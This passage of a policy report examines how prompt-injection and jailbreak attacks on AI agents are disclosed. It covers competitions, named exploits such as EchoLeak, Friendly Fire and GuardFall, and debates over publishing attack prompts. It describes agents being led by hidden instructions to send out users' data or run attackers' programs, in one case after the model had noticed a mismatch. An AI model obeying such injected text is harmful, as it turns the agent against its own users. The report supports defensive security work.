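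The organisers also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the commercial models whose weights are private. This was a sensible use of the results on transfer, but it leaves some risk because they had run each attack only once on each model. Attacks often fail on a second run even against the model they originally broke, and one that works half the time on a commercial model would have had an even chance of failing its only test there. The selection also did not protect users of Qwen3 VL or similar downloadable models, who have to install any better version themselves.

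Private sharing protects only those who receive the data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, but it is unclear whether Google received the attacks on its model, which had the highest attack success rate. Companies that build agents on these models did not receive the data, although they decide which tools an agent can use and could restrict them without waiting for a better model.

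For the 2025 competition, Zou and colleagues planned to release the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, so that vendors could not simply prepare for known attacks and criminals could not reuse them. But their report prints shortened versions of several successful attacks, one of which is reusable, so someone who wants a single good example may get most of what they need from the report.

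### Earlier collections

Researchers had released more in earlier work on chatbots. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* along with a program that automatically generates text to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Before publishing, they told the companies whose commercial models they had attacked. They argued that full release was justified because the method was simple, resembled earlier published work, and was something any determined team would have found. The companies could block the published examples, but anyone with the program could generate more.

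*JailbreakBench*, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, provided a standard set of harmful requests, a common scoring method and a public archive of attacks. Researchers had often withheld their attacks or counted successes in incompatible ways, so others could not repeat or compare their results. Chao and colleagues also shared the attacks with leading AI companies before publication.

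Other researchers widely used both releases to test new attacks and defences. Some early defences against the 2023 program worked by detecting its odd-looking text, but newer programs soon produced text that looked ordinary. There is much less evidence about use by criminals, who have no reason to publish what they do.

The argument for releasing these collections is weaker for attacks on agents. Someone who tricks a chatbot gets an answer they asked for, and may be able to find the same information elsewhere. A prompt injection makes an agent act against its user, for example by sending the user's files to an attacker. A collection of such attacks is closer to the exploit code Culp objected to than to a list of embarrassing chatbot answers.

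### Better defences, or defences that fit the test

A public collection of attacks has a benefit that private sharing cannot fully replace. Research groups can compare their defences fairly only if they test them against the same attacks, and few universities could spend $40,000 on prizes to collect new ones. Other groups can also use public attacks to check whether a claimed improvement is real.

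Developers may build defences that stop the published attacks and little else. Dziemian and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who adapted to each defence easily got past some with a reported attack success rate of zero. The defences' designers had tested them against fixed attacks, but a real attacker can change an attack after it fails. The 2026 competition included Meta's SecAlign-70B, a downloadable model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The downloadable models were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

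Keeping the collection private reduces this problem but does not remove it. A laboratory that receives thousands of attacks on its own model can train its next model on them, and that model's score on a related benchmark may then improve more than its resistance to new attacks. Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition and received data from it, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its later progress on Gray Swan's benchmark carries over to new attacks. Gray Swan intends to run competitions with new scenarios every quarter, which would help outsiders judge this because laboratories will not have trained on the new attacks.

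Old attacks are the easiest to release safely, but only if someone tests them repeatedly against current models from several vendors. Researchers could then compare defences on the public set and confirm the results on a private one. A defence that stops nearly all the public attacks but few of the private ones has probably been fitted to the published examples.

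## Case reports of published AI agent exploits

Outside competitions like Gray Swan's, researchers have published exploits for agents that companies and programmers already use. Their reports usually record whether they warned the vendor first, how the vendor responded and which details became public. These reports weren't designed as experiments, but they give some idea of how vendors behave when a real agent has a flaw.

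### Six publications

In June 2025, Aim Security published EchoLeak, a way for an outsider to steal a company's data by emailing someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. That August, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a new finding about AI agents almost every day in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. In a six-month investigation called IDEsaster, Ari Marzouk found more than thirty flaws in AI tools for programmers and could attack every tool tested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*.

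Three more publications came out in 2026. Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University found an attack called Comment and Control that worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub (SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Adversa AI's *GuardFall* tested 11 open-source agents. In July, the AI Now Institute published Friendly Fire, an attack that tricks a coding agent into running an attacker's program while the agent is checking someone else's code for security problems.

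| Publication | Products | Private notice | Fixes | What the finder released | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes, in January | Complete before publication | Full technical account | None, according to Microsoft |
| Month of AI Bugs, August 2025 | 15 named products | Yes, to every vendor | Some within days, others still missing at publication | 29 posts, 18 with a video | None reported |
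| IDEsaster, December 2025 | At least ten programming tools | Probably, since at least 24 flaws have CVE numbers | Unclear | Research report | None reported |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Three coding agents on GitHub | Yes, and all three vendors paid a reward | All three vendors patched | Details of the method | None reported |
| GuardFall, 30 June 2026 | 11 open-source agents | Adversa mentions none | Ten agents still exploitable | Scores, types of attack and test programs | None reported |
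| Friendly Fire, 8 July 2026 | Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex | Yes, to both vendors | None | Full description, and code without the harmful part | None reported |

The date for Friendly Fire comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

### A flaw that one vendor could fix for everyone

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. In January 2025 they found that, while answering a user's question, Copilot might read and follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email. Copilot would then send internal information to the attacker. The user didn't have to click on anything, and the email could also stop Copilot from citing it as a source.

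Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which tried a fix in April and found more problems in May. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who thought five months was very long for such a repair. Gruss attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own computers, so the repair protected every customer at once. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft announced the flaw only for transparency, since users had nothing to install.

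Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing. Under Project Zero's 90-day limit, the deadline for a report sent in January would have fallen no later than 1 May, before Microsoft had dealt with the problems it found in May. Publishing then would have given attackers a way to read company mail while the repair was incomplete. A deadline might also have made Microsoft hurry, so the case does not prove that waiting was better. But Microsoft seems to have spent much of the time learning about a new kind of flaw, which a deadline would not have made much easier.

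*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the full account, including the wording of the attack and ways to make it more reliable. The attack no longer worked on Copilot by the time this was published, so the remaining risk was to other products with a similar design. Gruss named MCP and Salesforce's Agentforce as possible examples and hoped that publication would alert other vendors to the danger. Unless Aim had warned them privately, those vendors learned the details on the same day as any attackers. Aim also sells protection against this kind of attack, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the wider danger.

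Publication also helped scholarship. It let Reddy and Gujral reconstruct in *EchoLeak* exactly how the attack got past each of Microsoft's protections, which would have been hard to do from a short notice that Microsoft had fixed a critical flaw.

The repair stopped EchoLeak but not similar attacks. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a set of three flaws in Copilot's search function that together let an attacker steal emails and files after one click, The Next Web reported. In August, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw that Varonis had found. SearchLeak needed a click and EchoLeak did not, which may mean Microsoft's defences had improved, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

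### Many vendors with different answers

Rehberger spent much of 2025 looking for flaws in AI agents, mostly coding agents, and reporting them to the vendors. In *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), published on his blog Embrace the Red, he wrote that many vendors fixed the flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. Some seemed unsure what to do about prompt injection, yet kept adding features that made it more dangerous.

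He published anyway, partly to draw attention to unresponsive vendors so that they would act, according to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025). Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, including four on the programming tool Windsurf and three each on Amp, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. The titles of two Amp posts announce a fix, and the posts on Claude Code and GitHub Copilot give CVE numbers.

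Schneier thought vendors needed this pressure, and private reports alone had clearly not persuaded all of them to act. It is harder to tell whether publication persuaded the rest. Rehberger did not report how many vendors responded in each way, and some vendors who ignored him in spring may have been just as slow in autumn. The most useful evidence would be a list of the flaws still open on 1 August and when each vendor fixed them.

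Customers of the slow vendors were at greater risk than Copilot's users, because attackers could read about a flaw that still worked. But these customers could also protect themselves by giving the agent fewer permissions or keeping it away from strangers' code. The post on the coding agent Cline included advice on how users could protect their data.

Publishing so many flaws in one month may have added to the risk. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws appeared together, and a company that used several of these agents had a new report to read almost every day. Halfway through the month, *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) made the reports easier to follow by summarizing each post so far in a sentence. The series ended with AgentHopper, a demonstration of an AI virus. Culp would probably have objected to that post most, because he had blamed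 published exploits for worms.

Rehberger's later paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), counts more than two dozen previously unknown flaws and sorts them into patterns that recur across products. Those patterns can help vendors whose products he didn't test. Finding them required examining many products, so a report to a single vendor would not have revealed them.

### A survey that names its products

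GuardFall comes closest of the six publications to prevalence data. Coding agents often run commands through a shell, the program that carries out typed instructions. Many agents first check each command against a list of dangerous ones. But the shell can rewrite a command before running it, so one that looked harmless to the agent may become harmful.

Adversa AI chose 11 popular agents and tested whether their checks could recognise five families of disguised commands. It reported that an attacker could exploit ten of them. The exception was Continue, which works out what the shell will do before deciding whether to allow a command.

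The count depends on which settings are compared. Three of the ten agents have a check that the disguised commands defeat, and two have a better check with gaps. Three have no such check and rely on the user to approve commands. The last two run commands inside a disposable container by default and fail only if the user turns it off. Counting those two as safe would lower the total to eight. But Continue also fails in the automatic mode of its command-line version, where 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. Judging Continue by this weaker setting, as Adversa did with the two agents that use containers, would have raised the total to 11 out of 11.

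Adversa also published how often the checks in named agents missed disguised commands. The check in opencode missed 16 of 16, Goose's missed 22 of 23, Roo-Code's missed 4 of 18, and Cline's, with its optional controls on, missed 2 of 13. The sets of commands differed, so the exact percentages are not comparable, but the gap between the first two agents and the last two is large enough to matter to a buyer. An attack works only if the language model also follows the injected request and the user has allowed the agent to act without approval.

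Publishing these scores probably gave attackers little technical help. The disguises are decades old, and anyone can download an open-source agent and test it in private. Maintainers benefited more, because Adversa released its test programs and described Continue's design, which Adversa thought an experienced engineer could copy in two days. If that estimate is right, even two weeks' notice before publication would have given willing maintainers enough time to copy it. Adversa does not mention giving such notice in its account, and it is hard to see how defenders benefited from not having it.

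### When vendors call the behaviour intended

Some vendors agree that an attack works but do not consider it a flaw in their product. OX Security studied how MCP starts a server as a program on the user's computer, and found that attackers could run their own commands in products that let outsiders influence this step. Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour was by design and declined to change the protocol. It considered the default secure and each product's developers responsible for checking what they passed to the protocol.

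OX reports that this one cause led to more than ten CVE numbers for critical or serious flaws in products built on MCP, and that its researchers ran commands on six live services. It argues that a restriction in Anthropic's official development kits would have protected all of these products at once. Anthropic's position leaves each developer to make a separate repair, and some will not. However, a restriction in the kits could break products that legitimately need to start their own programs. The disagreement is about who should make the repair, as in the earlier example of four companies that each hoped another would write the patch. Publishing the flaws did not change Anthropic's answer, but it gave developers and their customers a reason to check their own products.

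Friendly Fire fell outside the disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. AI Now told the companies about it anyway, and neither responded to ITPro's request for comment for *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. A company can exclude an attack from its policy without considering it harmless. The attack works only in modes that users have to switch on, which let the agent run commands without asking if it judges them safe. The companies may think that users accept this risk. But they also advertise these modes as safer than letting the agent run everything, so a user could reasonably expect some protection.

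The Hacker News (2026) points out that users have no patch to wait for. AI Now wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs the newer models detected a mismatch but ran the program anyway. AI Now repeated the attack many times but gave no success rate, so customers cannot use its results to tell which of the four models is safest.

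Waiting for a fix made little sense, and AI Now published its report before finishing its experiments so that users could protect themselves. It advises against letting any agent that can run commands read untrusted material. It removed the harmful program from the released code and offers the original only to AI laboratories and researchers who ask. This gives limited protection, because the report explains how the disguise works and a criminal would supply a different harmful program anyway. Security teams can safely use the harmless version as a test.

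The vendors in Comment and Control, by contrast, all patched their products quietly. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid a $100 reward, while Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. None of the three had issued a CVE number or a security advisory when the article appeared, so Guan's publication was the main public warning. Operators still running an older copy had no official reason to update, much like the Ollama operators whose security fix was not labeled as one.

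Small rewards also give researchers less reason to report privately. In Park and Park's model, researchers don't take part when a report earns them less than the search costs. A researcher who receives $100 for a critical flaw may gain far more from the attention that a named exploit brings.

### Why silence after publication proves little

No known attack has followed any of the six publications, but this is weak evidence that they were harmless. Microsoft could search its own records for signs of EchoLeak, but it has not explained how it did so, and the attack was designed so that users would not notice it. Most of the agents in GuardFall and Friendly Fire run on users' own machines, where no vendor can watch for attacks. A programmer whose password was stolen this way might never learn that an agent was involved.

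Known attacks are also rare for published flaws in general. VulnCheck's additions to its list in early 2026 equalled 1.4 percent of the flaws published then. The Month of AI Bugs and IDEsaster together contain about 55 flaws. If each had an independent 1.4 percent chance of a known attack, there would be a 46 percent chance of no known attacks on any of them. The lack of known attacks is therefore about what one would expect even if publication helps attackers of AI agents as much as attackers of other software.

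The cases are also a biased sample of vendors. A finder who gets a quick fix and a polite reply may write nothing, while one whom a vendor has ignored for months has more reason to publish. Vendors rarely announce flaws they find and fix themselves. Public cases therefore make vendors look worse than they are on average. Finders also tend to report the products they broke and leave out those they failed to break, and several of them sell protection for agents.

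None of the six cases has a comparison group. EchoLeak went well and the Month of AI Bugs went less smoothly, but EchoLeak involved one rich company with a flaw on its own servers, while the Month of AI Bugs involved many vendors of very different sizes. These differences prevent a fair comparison of how the finders disclosed the flaws. A better test would randomly assign publication dates to similar flaws, much as the trials of private notices randomized their emails. PHP2Shell and React2Shell do not provide the missing comparison either, since both were ordinary software flaws that a patch removed.

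### Whether to report prompt injections privately

Many vendors ask researchers to report every successful prompt injection privately. The security researcher Michael Bargury argued against this in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025). He wrote that blocking one prompt hardly protects anyone, because somebody will find another that works, often on the same day, and that announcing a "fix" therefore misleads users about their risk. Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. Security companies share new viruses so that others can recognise them, rather than reporting each one privately to Microsoft or Apple. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct.

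Disesdi Cox also believes that prompt injection has no patch, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In a November 2025 newsletter article, *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*, Cox criticised testers who publish the prompts they use. Defenders gain nothing from seeing these prompts, Cox argued, because blocking even 50,000 of them leaves a nearly endless number of variations, while an attacker can "pick one prompt, and iterate." Cox concluded that testers who publish a collection of prompts endanger every client they have ever had.

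Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quotes Cox's article at length and disputes it. Miessler, who also tests AI systems for clients, compares public prompts to Metasploit, a long-established tool that packages working exploits for anyone to use. People made the same objection to Metasploit, and he thinks such tools have helped defenders more than attackers. His support for this is weak because it comes from an AI system that used more than 64 agents to analyse arguments on both sides, not from measuring attacks. The results were mixed but leaned his way.

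His other arguments are better. Defenders can do more than patch, and stopping 50 to 90 percent of attacks is worthwhile. Serious attackers have also known for years how to combine and vary prompts automatically. He and the testers he knows keep prompts that worked against a client out of public collections. He and Cox both want this and differ mainly over whether testers already do it.

Whether partial protection offsets the harm of publication depends on how many more attacks follow. If publication leads every operator to add a defence that stops half of attempts, successful attacks increase only if attempts more than double. If the defence stops 90 percent, attempts would have to grow more than tenfold. But if only half of the operators add the 90 percent defence, successful attacks increase once attempts grow by more than about 80 percent. The trials of private notices suggest that getting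 half of operators to add a defence would be a good result. These calculations assume that attackers do not adapt to the defence, but they usually do adapt.

The cases only partly support the premise that Bargury and Cox share. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, many vendors fixed the flaws Rehberger reported to them, and all three vendors patched Comment and Control. These fixes blocked particular ways for injected instructions to do harm, such as sending data out of Copilot. The models still tended to follow the instructions, and a year later researchers found new ways to get data out of Copilot. Friendly Fire is the clearest example of an exploit that can't be patched, because the agent uses only abilities its users want it to have.

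Bargury's distinction between prompts and architecture fits this pattern quite well, but it is hard to apply to a single report. Aim's account of EchoLeak contained both a prompt and several routes. Microsoft needed both to reproduce the attack, but if the prompt had been published early, attackers would have known roughly where to look for the routes.

The comparison with malware is weaker. Bargury notes that security companies usually share a virus's hash, a short code that identifies the file without letting anyone run it. A hash of a prompt injection would be nearly useless because changing one letter changes the hash, and the attack may still work. Defenders would have to share the text of the attack itself. Malware samples also mostly come from real attacks, so at least one attacker already has them. Bargury's advice to share prompts quickly seems right for those that operators find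 in malicious emails, because an attacker already has them too, but this reason doesn't apply to prompts that a researcher has just invented.

Cox's claim that publication makes nobody safer is too strong. GuardFall gave maintainers a test and a design to copy, and Rehberger's posts told users which agents to restrict. But most of these benefits did not require publishing the exact wording of an attack. AI Now could have warned users to keep agents away from untrusted code without printing the text that fooled them. Other researchers would have found the result harder to check, but AI Now had already arranged to give them material on request.

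Miessler is right that attackers already know some of what researchers publish. GuardFall's disguises had been public for decades. Varonis's researchers apparently learned of the August 2026 flaw by questioning Copilot, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), and an attacker could have asked the same questions. But EchoLeak took a specialist team three months to find, and only one participant found the large family of reusable attacks in Gray Swan's 2026 competition. Dahlman's point about the effort of searching therefore applies to prompts too. Withholding a trick that anyone can look up achieves little, but when a prompt took months to find and works on several vendors' models, those vendors should get at least the kind of private warning that Aim gave Microsoft.

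## Disclosure practices that speed fixes across many vendors

To get EchoLeak fixed, Aim needed to warn only Microsoft, which had a security team to read the report and could repair Copilot on its own servers. But a flaw in an agent often involves several companies, some very small. Several practices could help a report reach a company that can act on it, though researchers have tested few of them on AI agents.

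### Whether vendors accept reports at all

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products, drawn from lists by Gartner, a market research firm. Ninety-six of the companies (36 percent) gave no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

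Companies that make models did better than the rest. Only 8 percent of them had no reporting channel, and 48 percent mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among platforms for data science and machine learning, 68 percent had no channel.

The policies mentioned prompt injection 14 times, ten of them as something the company would accept reports about. Piao and colleagues give this as a rate of 71 percent, but even if each of the ten mentions came from a different company, those companies would make up less than 4 percent of the 264. Most of the others did not mention prompt injection, though they may still accept reports about it. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, for example, has patched a flaw that involved prompt injection, although its policy does not mention AI.

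Companies were more willing to accept a flaw when it was described by its result. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data were favourable, compared with three of 11 mentions of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules. Someone reporting a flaw may do better to begin with the stolen customer records than with the injected sentence that led to the theft. This takes no extra work, though nobody has tested whether it helps.

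Policies have changed quickly in recent years. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and August 2025. Seven companies made such changes in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. The earliest change was in 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its reward scheme. Piao and colleagues also report that the software company Asana began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, but they give the month as March in one passage and June in another. Both dates look too early, since the attack became widely known only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

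Some of the silent companies have probably updated their policies since August 2025. But Gartner's lists leave out most of the individual developers who write MCP servers. Padilla found that many of these developers had no address for security reports, so the share of them without a reporting channel is probably well above 36 percent.

### How a report stalls

Product A from the invented survey runs on 400 servers, 240 of them open. Suppose its developer built it with a popular software kit that leaves password protection off, and a registry (a directory of MCP servers) recommends it. One operator uses it to connect an agent to customer records. A researcher discovers that anyone can connect to this operator's server and add text to a record, and that the agent will follow instructions in that text, including one to email the records out. Six parties could do something about this.

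| Party | What it could change | Whom this would protect | Why the report may stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | Train the model to resist more injected instructions | Users of every agent built on the model, but only partly | It considers the weakness well known, or the application's responsibility |
| Maker of the kit | Turn passwords on by default | Users of new products, and of old ones once their developers update | It considers the default a deliberate choice |
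| Developer of product A | Release a version that requires a password | Operators who install it | One volunteer maintains the product and gives no address |
| Registry | Warn visitors or remove the entry | People who have not installed the product yet | Nobody thinks of telling it |
| Hosting platform | Block connections that have no login | Its own customers | It leaves security to its customers |
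| Operator | Set a password and reduce the agent's permissions | Its own data | It never hears of the problem |

The researcher writes first to the developer of product A, who replies that the kit sets the default. The kit's maker says developers must choose their own settings, much as Anthropic told OX Security about MCP. The model's maker has a form for reporting prompt injection but wants proof that the model is at fault. All 240 servers remain open during these exchanges. The researcher does not write to the registry or the hosting platform because neither caused the flaw, although either could protect people within days.

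A researcher is much more likely to reach the companies needed for a repair when any one of them can make it alone than when all of them must act. Suppose three companies each have a 64 percent chance of offering a reporting channel, as in the survey, independently of the others. The researcher could reach all three only 26 percent of the time, but at least one of them 95 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore look for a repair that one company can make alone, even if that company did not cause the flaw.

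Piao and colleagues suggest an easy improvement: companies that build on someone else's model should either forward relevant reports to the model's maker or state which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them. At present, outsiders often cannot tell which model an application uses.

### One coordinator for every vendor

A coordinator such as CERT/CC takes a single report from the finder, contacts each affected vendor, records their replies and publishes one note. For example, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, found by different people, that each worked on several companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording.

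CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, 50 days before it published the note on 25 April. It notified Meta on 18 March, 38 days before publication, and X on 8 April, 17 days before.

In its statement, DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded no statement from the other six companies and marked them as "unknown", yet it wrote in the same note that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services. Perhaps some replied privately, but customers cannot tell from the note which services are now safer. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected products but has no entry for Microsoft.

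Christopher Cullen, who wrote the note for CERT/CC, had earlier written one about ChatGPT alone. That time the vendor replied, thanking the finder and describing its efforts to make its models safer. The silence in the later case fits the earlier example of four companies that each hoped another would write the patch, but two notes are too few to show that companies respond less readily when they share a problem with six others.

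The coordinator clearly saved the finders the work of locating seven security teams. Whether it sped up any repair is unknown. The economists found that vendors patched faster when CERT/CC was involved, but they studied ordinary software flaws. CERT/CC also rated these jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, so the vendors had less reason to hurry than they would for a flaw that lets strangers read company email.

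Setting one publication date for all vendors also gives the least time to the vendor notified last. Counting the disclosure period from that last notification would have been fairer to X, but it would have kept the jailbreaks secret for another 33 days and given attackers longer to find them. A coordinator can partly avoid this problem by spending the first few days working out which vendors to notify.

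Ideally, vendors whose products share a flaw release their patches on the same day, because the first patch may reveal the flaw to people who then attack the other vendors' customers. This requires an embargo that everyone keeps. In a message archived by Openwall (2026), a participant in a discussion of AI and disclosure says the relevant mailing lists accept embargoes of at most 14 days. Even that may be too long to keep a flaw secret, since a five-day embargo among Linux distributors, described by The Decoder, lasted only hours.

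### What deadlines achieve

Vendors take a coordinator's proposed date more seriously if publication will happen regardless. Since 13 November 2026, Project Zero has published each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, currently 90, whether or not a fix exists. Its old rule allowed up to 30 extra days after a fix for users to install it. Silvanovich considers this extra time pointless now that attackers learn so quickly from patches.

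The new rule favors vendors that fix flaws quickly. Under the old rule, the details appeared 30 days after the fix, whether the vendor fixed the flaw on day 10 or day 89. Now they appear 80 days after a fix on day 10 and one day after a fix on day 89. The 80 days will shrink to 20 when the limit falls to 30 days in 2028.

Workload was another reason for the change. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it could no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one was properly fixed. Setting a disclosure date in advance avoids that negotiation. This would be even more useful for a flaw in an agent, where six parties could each dispute whether their part of the fix was complete.

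Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* gives the dates of its reports, so readers can check how often vendors would have met the shorter limits. By 3 November, 46 of the reports listed for 2026 were at least 90 days old.

| Limit | Reports fixed within the limit | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 | 33% |
| 60 days | 21 | 46% |
| 90 days | 37 | 80% |

Vendors would probably have worked faster under a shorter limit. Sixteen of the 37 fixes that met the 90-day limit arrived after day 60, which suggests that some vendors plan their work around the limit. Even so, many vendors will have to work much faster by 2028 to avoid having unfixed flaws published.

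Vendors missed the limit on nine reports. They fixed three within 101 days and had not fixed the other six, five of which concern Android or Pixel phones, Google's own products. This is some evidence that Google does not use its deadline to embarrass rivals.

Before setting the new deadlines, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports most often. They worried most that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that engineers would fix flaws with a strict deadline before more dangerous ones without one, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. In response, Project Zero shortened the deadline in steps.

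Anthropic's new limits are similar, but it still waits after a patch appears before sharing full technical details, now for 30 days instead of 45. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will also agree on a longer timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and flaws that require changes to a specification. The specification exception could matter for MCP, because fixing a flaw in the protocol itself would require changing the standard and then every product that follows it.

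Anthropic also tries to limit the burden on maintainers by including a patch or other remedy where it can, and by agreeing on a pace before sending one project many reports. A survey team that finds the same missing password in 50 products could similarly write one set of instructions for fixing all of them.

### Early notice to downstream companies

Project Zero hopes its trial of early notices will speed up fixes that pass through several companies. The notices name the vendor and product but do not describe the flaw. Willis explained that a fix often reaches users late because other companies build the vendor's code into their own products and are slow to adopt the repaired version. An early notice gives these companies warning of an update. The same delay can affect agents if a kit's maker repairs it but MCP server developers keep using an old copy.

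The trial has produced little evidence about this delay so far. On 3 November, the list of fixed reports for 2026 had 57 entries, and for 46 Project Zero did not know when the fix first reached a user's device. In the other 11 cases, which involved Microsoft, Oracle, Apple and V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages), this happened on the day of the fix. These vendors can send updates directly to users, so their cases cannot show whether early notice helps companies further down the chain.

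Willis was confident that the notices would not help attackers, but the cohttp experiment makes that less convincing. A notice that names a small MCP server could narrow an attacker's search a great deal, unlike one that names a huge product such as Windows. For small products, it would be safer to send the early notice privately to the developers known to use them.

### One form for many recipients

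FLARE-AI lets a finder describe a flaw once and send the report to dozens of AI developers, coordinators and databases. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built it after surveying 12 existing reporting systems. It suggests recipients based on the systems the finder names. Its form has six required fields, while a finder who reports separately to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC must complete at least 30.

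The form also collects more kinds of information than any of the 12 other systems. Developers told Longpre and colleagues they need to know which version of a model the finder used, and whether the finder reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. Almost none have a field for whether the finder has already made the flaw public, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

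Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had found. These sessions revealed confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. But there are no data yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. The team has also deferred work on flaws that pass from one supplier to another, where reports about agents are most likely to stall.

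Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports in one place could attract attackers looking for unpatched flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but it cannot control what recipients do with them. If each recipient has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking a report, a report sent to 30 recipients has about a 45 percent chance of being leaked. Finders should therefore send the details only to those who can make or test a fix, and send the databases a summary later.

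An easy form also makes it easy to send a poor report to dozens of companies. Maintainers such as curl's already get more reports than they can handle. A large company that can sort reports automatically will cope better than a volunteer.

### Safer defaults

If the maker of a kit changes an unsafe default, many later products never have the flaw, whereas the practices above try to fix a flaw after it has spread. Suppose operators install another 400 copies of product A next year. If passwords are off by default, 60 percent, or 240, will be open. If passwords are on by default and a tenth of operators turn them off, only 40 will be open, which is 200 fewer. If private notices raised the repair rate by 12.7 percentage points, as they did in the Heartbleed trial, notifying the operators of 240 open servers would close only about 30 more than sending no notices.

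Nobody seems to have tested this in a trial with AI agents. The closest evidence from the trials of private notices is the case in which the outside supplier repaired nine websites by fixing one script. OpenClaw's change of default in January 2026 could have been a good natural experiment, but the published counts are not comparable, and a fair test would have to separate new installations from old ones.

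Changing a default can break products that depend on the old behaviour. The kit's maker must then handle the complaints, while most of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. A new default also doesn't affect existing installations unless an update changes their settings too. For prompt injection, an equivalent default would limit permissions, for example by asking the user before an agent sends anything outside the company. Users who tire of these questions may turn them off.

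A registry could refuse to list servers that fail a security test, but it would need a reliable test. If it relied on automated reports like those Oliveira and Fiser checked, it would mostly punish developers who had done nothing wrong. It could more safely check one simple fact, such as whether a new server lets its tools run without a password, and let the developer explain a deliberate exception. Hosting platforms could also require a login by default.

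### Naming vendors after a deadline

Some companies will not change an unsafe default unless keeping it has consequences for them. A researcher could privately send each vendor its vulnerability rate, announce a second scan in 60 days, and publish the rates from that second scan with product names. A vendor that fixes its default before the second scan would then have a lower published rate.

The experiments with spam rankings suggest that some organisations respond to public comparison, but nobody has tested this with vulnerability rates for agents. A trial could randomly assign products to 30 or 90 days' notice before publication, or to no publication during the trial, and compare how quickly their rates fall. With only three products, the result would mostly reflect chance, so the trial would need a survey of perhaps dozens.

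The second scan must cover the same servers as the first. Otherwise a vendor's rate could fall only because insecure test machines had disappeared. The researcher would also have to allow for operators who never install updates, since a vendor can release a good fix and still have a poor rate after 60 days. A separate figure for new installations would be fairer.

### What European law now requires

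The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices supplied in the European Union. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report is due within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

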